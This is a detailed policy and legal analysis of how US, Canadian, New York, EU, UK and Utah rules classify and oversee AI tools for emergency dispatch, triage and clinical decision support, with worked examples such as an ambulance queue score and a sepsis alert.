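The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern federal agencies' use of AI. It imposes extra duties on "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The word "a" means that a decision can have more than one principal basis, so a tool can qualify even when an official makes the decision herself and has her own reasons for it.

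The memorandum also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, such as emergency services, and the diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment of patients. If a federal agency ran the queue score, say for ambulances in a large national park, it would have to treat the tool as high-impact or justify why it was not. Treating it as high-impact would mean testing the tool before use, assessing its impact, monitoring it, training the staff, and providing for human oversight and appeals. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the tool unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

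Whether a score is a "principal basis" for a decision is a matter of degree, and screen layout can affect it. When the list is sorted by score, the score determines who gets the next crew unless someone intervenes. If the list were sorted by waiting time and the score appeared in a side column, the dispatcher would have to take an active step to use it. It would then be harder to call the score a principal basis, even though the model and its accuracy would be the same.

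An administration can withdraw M-25-21 without consulting Congress, and M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum, M-24-10, that was about a year old. The federal review system seems to have been in use in July 2026, when Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists described it in New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). Under that system, federal agencies must determine whether an AI use could harm people's rights, privacy, health or safety, and higher-impact uses go through further evaluation. Anyone relying on the memorandum should still confirm its status with OMB.

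### Canada's "make or support"

Canada's Treasury Board, which sets management rules for the federal government, first issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The Directive applies to systems that federal institutions use to make or support administrative decisions, which are broadly decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The queue score would fall under the Directive from the day it was installed, however often staff reordered the list.

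The institution then completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects are. At the two lower levels, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, a person must make the final decision. A tool that influences which patient gets an ambulance first should be placed at one of the upper levels, because its worst effects cannot be undone. The dispatcher would then have to make the final decision, and an assessor would again have to ask whether a dispatcher who reorders 2 patients in 100 is really doing so. The broad trigger postpones that question, but it at least requires the institution to describe and assess the tool first.

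### How New York changed its definition

New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, has changed so often that many summaries of it are wrong. The New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024) defined an automated decision-making system as software used "to automate, support, or replace human decision-making", expressly including systems that apply predefined rules. State agencies could use such a system for functions that materially affected someone's rights, safety or welfare only under "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the tool's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have authority to change the outcome. The definition of human review did not specify how long it should take, so a trained dispatcher with full authority and eight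 seconds per patient could arguably have satisfied it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 21 December 2024. Its main provisions were due to apply a year later but never did. On 14 February 2025, Hochul signed amendments that removed the human-review and impact-assessment rules, according to the newsletter Byte Back. The marked-up bill from the New York State Assembly strikes out "support", inserts "materially" before "automate", and limits the definition to decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal. The definition in Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 401* (2025) therefore covers a tool that screens applicants for a dispatcher's job, but not one that ranks patients for dispatchers to send crews to.

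Legislators tried again with a bill from the New York State Assembly (2025), which restored "automate, support, or replace" and impact assessments, and extended the rules from state agencies to counties, cities and fire districts. LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025) records that Hochul signed the Senate version on 19 December 2025. This article was also due to take effect after a year, but legislators repealed it before then. BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026) shows a further amendment signed on 13 February 2026, and the companion text from the New York State Assembly (2026) begins by repealing the new article and the accompanying inventory of decision-making tools.

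The amending text and the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, which compares all four enactments, both indicate that the article was repealed. However, the New York State Senate still listed it on its website as *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* (2026) in the revision of 27 February 2026, with a note that it would lapse in July 2028. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of the law, found that none of the impact-assessment or human-review requirements had ever bound an agency.

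Two remaining provisions could affect the queue score. The first is an inventory of state agencies' AI systems. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 103-E* covers systems whose recommendations would "meaningfully influence" activities affecting the public's safety, welfare or rights, and it lists "the functioning of emergency services" as an example. A state agency that ran the queue score would therefore have to report it. But the section excludes basic calculations and certain rule-based systems, so a simple points table might be exempt even if a machine-learning model that produced the same order would not be. The duty also falls on state agencies, while counties and cities dispatch most ambulances.

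The other provision protects public employees, and since the February 2026 amendment it has also covered county, city, town and village staff. A public employer may not use an AI system in a way that transfers to the system "existing duties and functions currently performed by employees". One of a dispatcher's existing duties is deciding who gets the next ambulance. If dispatchers follow the queue score 98% of the time, their union could argue that the county has transferred that duty, and the county would have to reply that dispatchers still decide. The protection expires on 1 July 2028. Until then, the extent of human involvement may matter more in New York as a labour issue than as a patients' rights issue.

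### Broad and narrow triggers

The usual argument for a narrow trigger is that it reduces compliance work. The Manhattan Institute reports that the sponsor's memorandum for the first New York amendment cited concern about unnecessarily burdensome provisions as a reason for the cuts. Almost any program supports some decision, so a broad trigger could cover almost all software. Suppose an ambulance service has 30 pieces of software, 2 of which affect the order in which patients get help. If each impact assessment takes three weeks of staff time, a broad trigger requires 90 weeks of work and a well-aimed narrow one requires 6. The broad trigger may also produce worse assessments, because people who must complete 30 similar forms tend to stop thinking about them.

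A rule that treated every government transaction like a medical emergency could also slow down a lot of harmless work and forgo some benefits of automation. The Manhattan Institute cites an estimate by Alan Turing Institute researchers that 84% of the UK central government's complex but repetitive transactions are highly automatable. These are mostly permits, claims and similar paperwork, so the estimate has little bearing on ambulances.

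Supporters of a broad trigger can partly answer this objection. The 2024 New York definition exempted calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets, provided that they did not materially affect anyone's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or welfare. A staff rota in a spreadsheet would have been exempt, but the ranked spreadsheet from which the Ontario health officer signed forty isolation orders probably would not have been, had a New York state agency used it. That seems the right result. Legislators can base exemptions on a tool's effects on people rather than the type of software.

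Their better argument concerns incentives. Under a narrow trigger, an organisation can avoid its duties by putting a person between the software and the outcome, and this costs least when that person rarely intervenes. SCHUFA and the British test are both meant to close this loophole, but both require evidence of what the person really does, which the organisation holds, if it has gathered any. SCHUFA is also open to the earlier objection that a more accurate tool would bring more legal trouble. A trigger based on support avoids both problems because the organisation's duties stay the same whether it adds a passive human or improves the tool.

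New York's inventory suggests that broad wording achieves little if agencies interpret it for themselves. New York Focus found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported any AI that could directly affect the public, for a total of 19 programs. The list included Google Translate but not the facial recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used since 2010 to detect fraud. Two agencies used the threat-monitoring service Dataminr, but the inventory listed it for only one of them. The head of the state's technology office conceded that the list was probably smaller than it should be, although he could not tell how much agencies had withheld for security or privacy reasons. Langevin thought the guidance was ambiguous and gave the example of tools that help triage child welfare cases, which agencies might consider internal even though the tools arguably affect the public.

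California's narrower wording did no better. The state reported that none of its agencies had used AI in a high-risk way the previous year, despite public controversy over several programs. Agencies in both states had a reason to classify their own tools as outside the definition. New York's technology office did not independently validate what agencies sent it, and its updated guidelines leave risk assessments largely to the agencies. Who applies the test, and whether anyone checks the result, may therefore matter as much as the wording.

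For emergency services, the most defensible rule is probably one that covers every tool that supports decisions about people but requires very little for most of them. A service would list each tool with a sentence on what it does, and would have to do more only where an error could cause serious or irreversible harm. The translation program would need only that entry, while the queue score would also need testing, an impact assessment and a check on whether dispatchers catch its mistakes. Canada's Directive comes closest to this, but its levels depend on a questionnaire that the institution fills in about its own system, so an official who wants to put a tool into service quickly has a reason to understate its effects.

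## Classifying emergency call, dispatch and triage tools under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider must classify a tool before selling it or putting it into service. Like Canada's Directive, the Act therefore leaves the first classification to a party with an interest in the result. Nobody knows at that stage how often dispatchers will follow the tool, so its class depends on what the provider intends it to do. Dispatchers left the ambulance queue score unchanged for 98 patients in 100, but its class would be the same if they had left it unchanged for only 60.

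An AI tool can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, where point 5(d) covers emergency services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed reading of that list. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means, but national regulators will probably follow them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's briefing *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

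The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission had planned to consult the AI Board, where member states are represented, before adopting one. Uuk's (2026) summary of the Board's 18 November meeting, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, does not mention the guidelines. The examples below therefore come from the draft, and the Commission could still change them.

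### What the tool is and what it is for

The Act applies only to AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that only executes rules written by people falls outside this definition. A protocol card on a screen, which always gives the same code for the same answers, is therefore probably not an AI system. But a product described as "rule-based" may still be one, because the European Parliament and Council's amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), includes expert systems in a list of AI technologies.

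As with New York's inventory, a simple points table can therefore fall outside rules that cover a machine-learning model, even if the table is used to send ambulances with no human involved and the model only advises a dispatcher. The service would still have to check the table against other laws, including Article 22 of the GDPR.

The next step is to establish the tool's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The sales materials are therefore worth keeping after purchase. In the draft, the European Commission warns that a provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude emergency use if its marketing promotes that use. A general-purpose system can also count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

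An emergency service can become a provider without intending to. This could happen if a dispatch manager pastes the waiting calls into a general-purpose assistant and asks which patient should go first. If the assistant's provider had clearly ruled out such uses, the service has probably changed the system's purpose, and Article 25 would give it the duties of a provider, including technical documentation for a model it did not build. Under the amended article, the original provider need not help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

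### Emergency uses on the high-risk list

Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches first responders or sets dispatch priorities, or triages emergency patients. The European Commission would count emergency texts and video as calls. National law determines which services are first responders. The Commission's examples include police, fire, ambulance, and search and rescue.

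The Act's wording on triage is clumsy. Read literally, it refers to dispatching "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", although such systems are not dispatched. The Commission repeats this reading in its list of covered systems, but its examples make more sense because they include software that ranks patients in an emergency department.

| Tool in the draft guidelines | Draft classification | What decides it |
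|---|---|---|
| Assigns urgency to 112 calls and routes responders | High-risk | It classifies calls and sets priorities |
| Listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | It helps classify the call by severity |
| Flags life-threatening calls still waiting in the queue | High-risk | It separates urgent calls from the rest |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send staff | High-risk | It helps decide where responders go |
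| Interprets fire or flood data so that planners can position crews in advance | Covered but exempt | It prepares for a later human assessment |
| Shows an on-site commander where casualties are and their body temperatures | Covered but exempt | It organises facts without ranking patients |
| Transcribes calls and picks out relevant keywords | Outside point 5(d) | It does not evaluate or classify the call |
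| Models how a wildfire might spread, with no link to dispatch | Outside point 5(d) | It forecasts in general |

A transcription tool may identify "relevant keywords" without being high-risk, but an assistant that listens for keywords suggesting a medical emergency is high-risk. The difference seems to be whether the software interprets the words. If a transcript contains "slurred speech", the call-taker still has to recognise a possible stroke. Software that turns the phrase red because it suggests a stroke has begun to assess severity. The keyword alerts in Hamilton County, Tennessee, would probably be high-risk in Europe, since they single out calls that need a supervisor's attention.

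Emergency department software can fall under both product law and Annex III. The Commission's draft includes only triage tools that perform no clinical assessment or diagnosis among its examples, and many tools that rank patients by their symptoms and vital signs will be medical devices. The draft is unclear on whether a device that is high-risk under product law is also high-risk under Annex III. The amended Act supports the reading that it is, because Article 43 now specifies which assessment procedure to follow when a system falls under both. This matters because the impact assessment in Article 27 and the right to an explanation in Article 86 depend on whether a system is high-risk under Annex III.

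### Exceptions for minor tasks

A tool covered by point 5(d) can still avoid the high-risk class under Article 6(3). The provider must show that the tool is meant to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as putting data into a fixed format or finding duplicates
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
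- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching documents

The Commission would interpret these conditions narrowly. It reads each one in light of a common rationale, that such tools do not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision, but it does not add a separate test of how dangerous the tool is. Under Recital 53 of the Act, a tool has no material influence if it does not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making.

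The draft distinguishes general information from an opinion on the case. A tool that displays the service's stroke guidance may be preparatory, but one that displays "possible stroke" is not, because it evaluates the patient. The Commission also excludes scores, rankings and labels such as "useful" or "less useful" from the exception for procedural tasks. Recommendations therefore count as material even if dispatchers reject half of them, whereas under SCHUFA it matters how strongly the lender draws on the score.

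The exceptions in Article 6(3) do not apply if the system profiles people, for instance by evaluating their health or behaviour. Sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, but estimating how ill a patient is from a caller's answers almost certainly would be. Most triage tools therefore cannot use the exceptions, because their purpose is to assess a patient's condition.

The Commission would classify several components as a single system if together they materially influence an individual decision in a high-risk use, so providers could not avoid high-risk classification by splitting a product into parts that look harmless on their own. A procedural component can remain exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed the outputs that influence the decision.

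A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before the tool goes on the market and register the tool in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council kept this register but shortened its entries, so providers must still name the exception but no longer have to summarise why it applies. To see the reasoning, an emergency service that finds a product there would need to ask the provider for the full assessment, which regulators can also demand. Tools that fall outside point 5(d) leave no such record, which gives providers some incentive to argue that their product is outside the point rather than covered by an exception.

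### A person with the final say

Leaving the final decision to a person does not take a tool out of the high-risk class. In the draft, the European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a tool's purpose, and that human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk classification. The human's role can help show that a task is only procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot obtain an exemption just by requiring someone to approve each output.

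This approach closes the loophole that narrower triggers leave open, but it also puts a tool that can only suggest upgrading a call in the same class as software that dispatches ambulances on its own. The provider of the upgrade-only tool might fairly object that the tool's errors would usually waste a journey, while an error by a tool that downgrades calls could lead to a death. The upgrade-only tool still carries some risk, because dispatchers may come to treat the lack of a suggestion as reassurance. Article 14 partly eases the problem by scaling oversight measures to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

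The Commission is less consistent about fires. The draft guidelines exempt the tool for positioning crews, partly because analysts and "the competent commander" will evaluate and confirm its results, but treat the tool that recommends staff allocation as high-risk, even though it also supports people rather than replacing them. If a risk map shades three valleys dark red for a commander who has three crews, it practically determines where they go. The provider could still argue that the map is preparatory because it names no crew. The final guidelines would be more useful if they explained how specific such a map can be before it becomes a recommendation.

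### Transcribing a call and suggesting its priority

The invented call about the dizzy 61-year-old father shows how the steps apply to two tools that a vendor might well sell together. The first, which produces a live transcript, is an AI system because speech recognition infers words from sound. Its stated purpose is to save the dispatcher from asking the daughter to repeat herself. It does not classify the call, so under the draft it falls outside point 5(d). The provider therefore needs no exception and has nothing to register.

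This answer could change if the software also inferred from the daughter's voice that she was panicking, because emotion recognition is a separate high-risk entry in Annex III. A three-line summary is harder to classify, and the draft has no example of one for emergency calls. A summary need not assign any urgency, which favours treating it like a transcript. But it selects what the dispatcher reads, and the Commission denies the procedural exception to software that filters out or hides documents in the draft's discussion of visa files. A service should probably get a written explanation from the provider before relying on a summary being outside the high-risk class.

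The second tool reads the transcript and suggests a low priority code, which the dispatcher can accept or change. If a trained model produces the code, the tool is an AI system, and its purpose is to evaluate and classify an emergency call. None of the exceptions applies. Assigning a priority code does more than change the transcript's format, the dispatcher has not yet completed an assessment for the tool to improve or compare with earlier ones, and the code is too specific to be preparatory. The tool also profiles the father by estimating how ill he is, which alone would rule out an exception. The tool is therefore high-risk, even though the dispatcher can change the code.

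The vendor could instead have the second tool flag possible errors after the dispatcher has chosen a code. The draft accepts quality checks on finished human work as improvements, but the tool would still profile the father if it found errors by estimating his condition itself. A check that only looked for blank fields would have a much stronger case for exemption.

If the transcript feeds the priority tool, the two form one high-risk system, and the vendor cannot treat transcription as a separate, unregulated product. The provider's testing should cover both, because a transcript that turns "slurred" into "slow" could produce the wrong code even if the priority model worked perfectly.

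### Duties that follow

A tool classified as high-risk can still be used, but it is subject to duties on matters such as accuracy, risk management and record-keeping, and to four provisions that directly affect the dispatcher and the patient (Articles 14, 26, 27 and 86). Of these four, the 2026 amendment changed only Article 27, and the changes were modest.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. A tool that locked the priority code after five seconds would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. Requiring a two-minute form for each override is less clearly unlawful, although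 it would discourage overrides when calls are waiting.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These people need not be the ones taking the calls. A service might appoint a shift supervisor to oversee 12 dispatchers who each handle 10 calls an hour, which would leave the supervisor at most 30 seconds per call. The supervisor could notice that the tool had failed but could not review every code, so the dispatchers would also need the authority and training to reject the tool's suggestions. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and inform people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

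Article 27 requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess a tool's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use it, who could be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then report the results to the regulator. A service that has already completed a data protection impact assessment can now reuse the relevant parts. The Commission issued a draft questionnaire on 16 November and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers will have to use the questionnaire once the Commission finalises it.

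Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The father could ask what part the tool played in the decision not to send an ambulance and what the main elements of that decision were. Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if the decision was not solely automated. If he had died, it is less clear that his family could use the right, because it belongs to the person affected by the decision.

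National negligence law and product liability rules, not these provisions, determine who is liable for a death. Being appointed to oversee the tool does not make a person liable, and a provider that met every requirement could still face a claim. Regulators can fine companies that break the Act, but each member state decides how far they can fine its public authorities, and a fine doesn't compensate the family. The Act also doesn't give anyone the legal power to make the decision that the tool supports.

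### When the duties start

For emergency tools classified under Annex III, the main duties apply from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready. High-risk systems classified under product law have until 2 August 2028, so a provider whose triage tool falls under both routes would be wise to work to the 2027 date. Article 86 was not postponed, but it relies on a classification that does not apply until December 2027, so it probably has no practical effect on these tools before then.

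The amended Article 111(2) sets a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities already use. Some secondary sources instead give 31 December 2030, which probably comes from a separate rule for the EU's own large IT systems, as the European Commission explains in its draft.

The transitional rule covers every copy of a software model, including those sold later. Suppose a vendor sells its first copy of a priority tool in October 2027, and a city ambulance service buys the same version in 2029. The service would have until August 2030 to comply, although it bought the tool more than a year after the duties began. If the vendor significantly changes the design in the meantime, the vendor, as provider, must comply fully at that point. Retraining the tool might well count as a significant change, but Article 111(2) does not define the term, and software of this kind often changes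 several times a year.

The 2030 deadline applies only to systems "intended to be used by public authorities". A tool sold only to private ambulance companies could therefore avoid the new duties indefinitely if its design never changed significantly. However, a court might count a company that answers emergency calls for a city as a public authority for this purpose.

Providers also lack most of the technical standards that would help them comply. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one standard, on quality management. An emergency service that contracts for a priority tool now therefore has no finished European standard for human oversight to cite,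 and would have to write its own requirements into the contract, such as how many seconds an override may take.

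## Recommendations to clinicians

Under the EU AI Act, a triage tool stays in the high-risk class even if a clinician makes the final decision. The clinician's role matters far more under US medical device law. Software that advises doctors or nurses can be exempt from device regulation if they are able to check the basis of its recommendations themselves, which they often don't have time to do in emergency medicine.

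### When advice is not a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software meant to help diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress put some decision support beyond its reach by adding section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Under section 520(o)(1)(E), a software function is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

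1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

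If a function fails any criterion, its manufacturer must meet the FDA's device requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. Failing a criterion does not by itself make the software the legal decision-maker or bar a hospital from using it.

The FDA published its interpretation of the criteria on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but the current text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), contains dozens of examples. Several distinguish a single measurement from a pattern. One blood pressure reading from a clinic visit is medical information, while a stream of readings from a monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* treats the new wording on patterns as a clarification rather than a real change. The distinction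 already makes a lot of emergency software a device, because the sickest patients are usually attached to monitors.

The FDA has relaxed its position on software that gives only one recommendation. It still reads the third criterion as covering options for a professional to consider, not a specific diagnosis or instruction. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. A tool may therefore recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The tool is still legally a device, so the FDA could start enforcing the rules without asking Congress. The National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option was appropriate. If two infectious disease specialists would choose different antibiotics, the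 vendor's claim that only one is appropriate is doubtful.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The fourth criterion is the one that comes closest to asking who decides. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer tell users, in plain language:

- what the software is for, and for which users and patients
- what information it needs, and how good that information has to be
- how the manufacturer developed and tested the algorithm, on what data, and with what results
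- which facts about this patient it used, and which were missing or unexpected

A manufacturer cannot use a complicated model or a trade-secret method as a reason to avoid this. It also should not overwhelm the doctor with documents. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the revised guidance emphasizes usability much more than the 2022 version did, with the details that matter for the decision presented first.

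Two of the FDA's examples show how demanding this is. In one, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the label describes its purpose and users, and the doctor has plenty of time. The FDA still considers it a device because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the record it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables drove the recommendation. In the other, software ranks treatments for depression and discloses its inputs, but it fails because the doctor cannot read the full studies behind the ranking or see which of them best match the patient.

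The criterion concerns what the manufacturer intends the software to make possible. A doctor who accepts every recommendation without opening the explanation does not turn the software into a medical device. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the lenders' behaviour helped make the score count as a decision. A hospital therefore cannot use a product's exemption as evidence that its doctors review the product's recommendations.

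### Urgent decisions

Under the fourth criterion, the FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Automation bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because no alert appeared, and the agency believes this bias gets worse when there is no time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive task cannot meet the criterion.

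In its 2022 guidance, the FDA discussed automation bias and urgency under the third criterion, as signs that software was directing the clinician instead of advising. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the agency has moved automation bias to the fourth criterion and now considers urgency under both. The 6 January version still said that urgent tools fail the third criterion, which the National Law Review described as a possible oversight. The 29 January correction deleted references to time-critical decisions on two pages. Some of the examples still cite both criteria, so the move isn't quite complete.

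The change affects what a vendor would have to fix. If an urgent tool failed only because it gave orders, the vendor could reword them as options. But softer wording or a better explanation won't help if the tool fails because nobody has time to check it.

In many of the FDA's paired examples, whether the agency would regulate a tool depends on urgency. It would leave alone a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. It would leave alone software that chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but not for acute back pain after an accident. Emergency departments mostly see urgent cases, so much of the software that advises them on diagnosis and treatment will be regulated. This gives vendors a reason to describe tools for urgent decisions as if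 they were for non-urgent ones.

### A sepsis alert in two rooms

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat quickly. Suppose two companies sell alerts for it. The open alert shows "possible sepsis" with the patient's temperature, a pulse of 118, a five-hour-old lactate result (from a blood test that can indicate poor circulation), a note that the white cell count is missing, and the guideline criteria these facts match. The closed alert shows only "sepsis risk: 82".

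| | On a ward, with ten minutes | In a resuscitation room, with forty seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Open alert | The doctor learns that a nurse took the pulse straight after physiotherapy, and repeats it | The same facts are on the screen, but the doctor is securing an airway |
| Closed alert | The doctor can examine the patient afresh, but cannot find out what produced the 82 | The doctor can follow the number or ignore it |

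The FDA would probably regard the software as a device in all four cases, though some are clearer than others. It lists an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis as a device, and makes no exception for wards or for alarms that display their inputs. The closed alert fails the fourth criterion on the statute's own wording in either setting, because it gives the doctor no basis to review. The open alert on the ward has the best case for exemption. Section 520(o)(1)(E) does not mention time, the guidance is not binding, and federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The software's maker could therefore argue that ten minutes is enough to check everything on the screen. The FDA could answer that alarms are built for decisions that cannot wait, which seems the better argument for this kind of software.

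The maker could instead remove the alarm and have the tool produce a list for the morning round that matches each patient's recorded results to a sepsis guideline and suggests tests to consider. That version would be more likely to avoid device regulation and would leave more room for the doctor's judgement, but it would be no use to a patient who deteriorates at two in the morning. The design that best preserves a doctor's independence may not save the most lives, which is a good reason not to count device status against a tool. The FDA authorised an AI sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024, so regulation does not keep such products out of hospitals.

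Device status also depends on the use the manufacturer intends, not on where the tool is used. If a hospital buys the morning list for its wards and then uses it in the resuscitation room, the label will still describe a user with time to think, and the hospital has to notice that this description no longer fits.

### Acts reserved to a licensed person

Device law regulates the product. Other laws allow only a person to perform certain acts, and how they describe those acts determines how much software may do. The US state laws below, passed in 2024 and 2025, take quite different approaches.

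| Law | What a person must do | What software may do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A physician or other competent licensed professional must decide whether to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | Advise, if it considers the individual patient and not only group data |
| Arizona HB 2175 | An insurer's medical director must personally review denials based on medical necessity | Advise, but the director may not rely solely on the advice |
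| Texas SB 1188 | A practitioner must act within their licence and review records that AI creates | Recommend a diagnosis or treatment, if the practitioner tells patients about the AI |
| Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | A licensed professional must make therapeutic decisions and conduct all therapeutic communication | Draft treatment plans for the professional's approval, but not detect emotions or mental states |
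| Nevada AB 406 | A human provider must deliver mental health care directly to patients | Administrative work, which the provider must check |

California's law applies to health plans and insurers, so the decisions it reserves for humans are about coverage, not treatment. It doesn't apply to an emergency doctor who follows a sepsis alert. The law bans software from denying, delaying or modifying care, so an insurer could reasonably conclude that software may approve a request on its own. Another sentence requires a licensed professional to make every "determination of medical necessity". That could include approvals, although the sentence refers back to a provision about denials. Excluding approvals makes sense, because a patient has little reason to object when an insurer approves a scan.

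SB 1120 is more specific than most rules about what the human must do. The professional must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Suppose an insurer's physician receives 120 proposed denials for a four-hour shift, which allows two minutes for each. That might be enough time to review a request for a second pair of crutches, but hardly enough for a disputed cancer drug when the patient has a long clinical history. California sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would have to show from the files that the physician had not considered the required information.

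Arizona's "solely" is also weaker than the FDA's "primarily". A medical director who gives the software nine-tenths of the weight and the patient's file one-tenth has relied on the software primarily but not solely.

The Texas law is the most relevant to ordinary hospital practice, and it expressly permits software to advise on diagnosis. The mental health laws are much stricter. An Illinois therapist may approve a treatment plan that software drafted, but may not let a chatbot talk a client through it. The legislators who wrote the mental health laws were mainly worried about software replacing therapists in conversations with clients. None of the five laws specifically addresses emergency treatment. The main restriction there is the older rule, in every state, that only licensed people may practise medicine.

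### Professional duty and the safety officer in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that a clinician can review. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) generally treats decision support as a medical device if it applies automated reasoning to a patient's data for a medical purpose. A sepsis alert that shows its reasoning would therefore be a device in the UK, even if a doctor had ample time to review it.

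The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors, says doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when they use AI. They must also work within their competence, which should include knowing enough about a tool to use it safely. A doctor who gives fluids to a patient with heart failure because the screen displayed an 82 cannot defend that decision to the GMC by saying they followed the screen. But the GMC has no power over the company that chose the formula or the hospital that chose the threshold.

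In England, two NHS standards partly fill this gap. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that puts it into use. Both must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing clinical risk, who oversees a hazard log and approves a written safety case. For the open sepsis alert, the hospital's officer might record as a hazard that the software relies on an old lactate result, and require the screen to display the age of every result. The officer does not decide how to treat any patient, but has to consider the tool's risks before doctors use it. Because the officer works for the organisation that wants the tool, the standard depends on the officer being able to refuse approval.

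The MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Its call for evidence, which closed in early February 2026, covered how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, health organisations and individual professionals. The commission was due to make its recommendations during 2026. A hospital should check these and the government's response before relying on the current arrangement.

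### Utah's prescription trial

All these rules assume that a clinician will perform the clinical act, but Utah is testing the use of software to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), described the scheme as the country's first state-approved programme to let an AI system "legally participate in medical decision-making" on renewals. Doctronic runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service.

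A patient verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent health changes, and then authorises a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, including some that are not trivial, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

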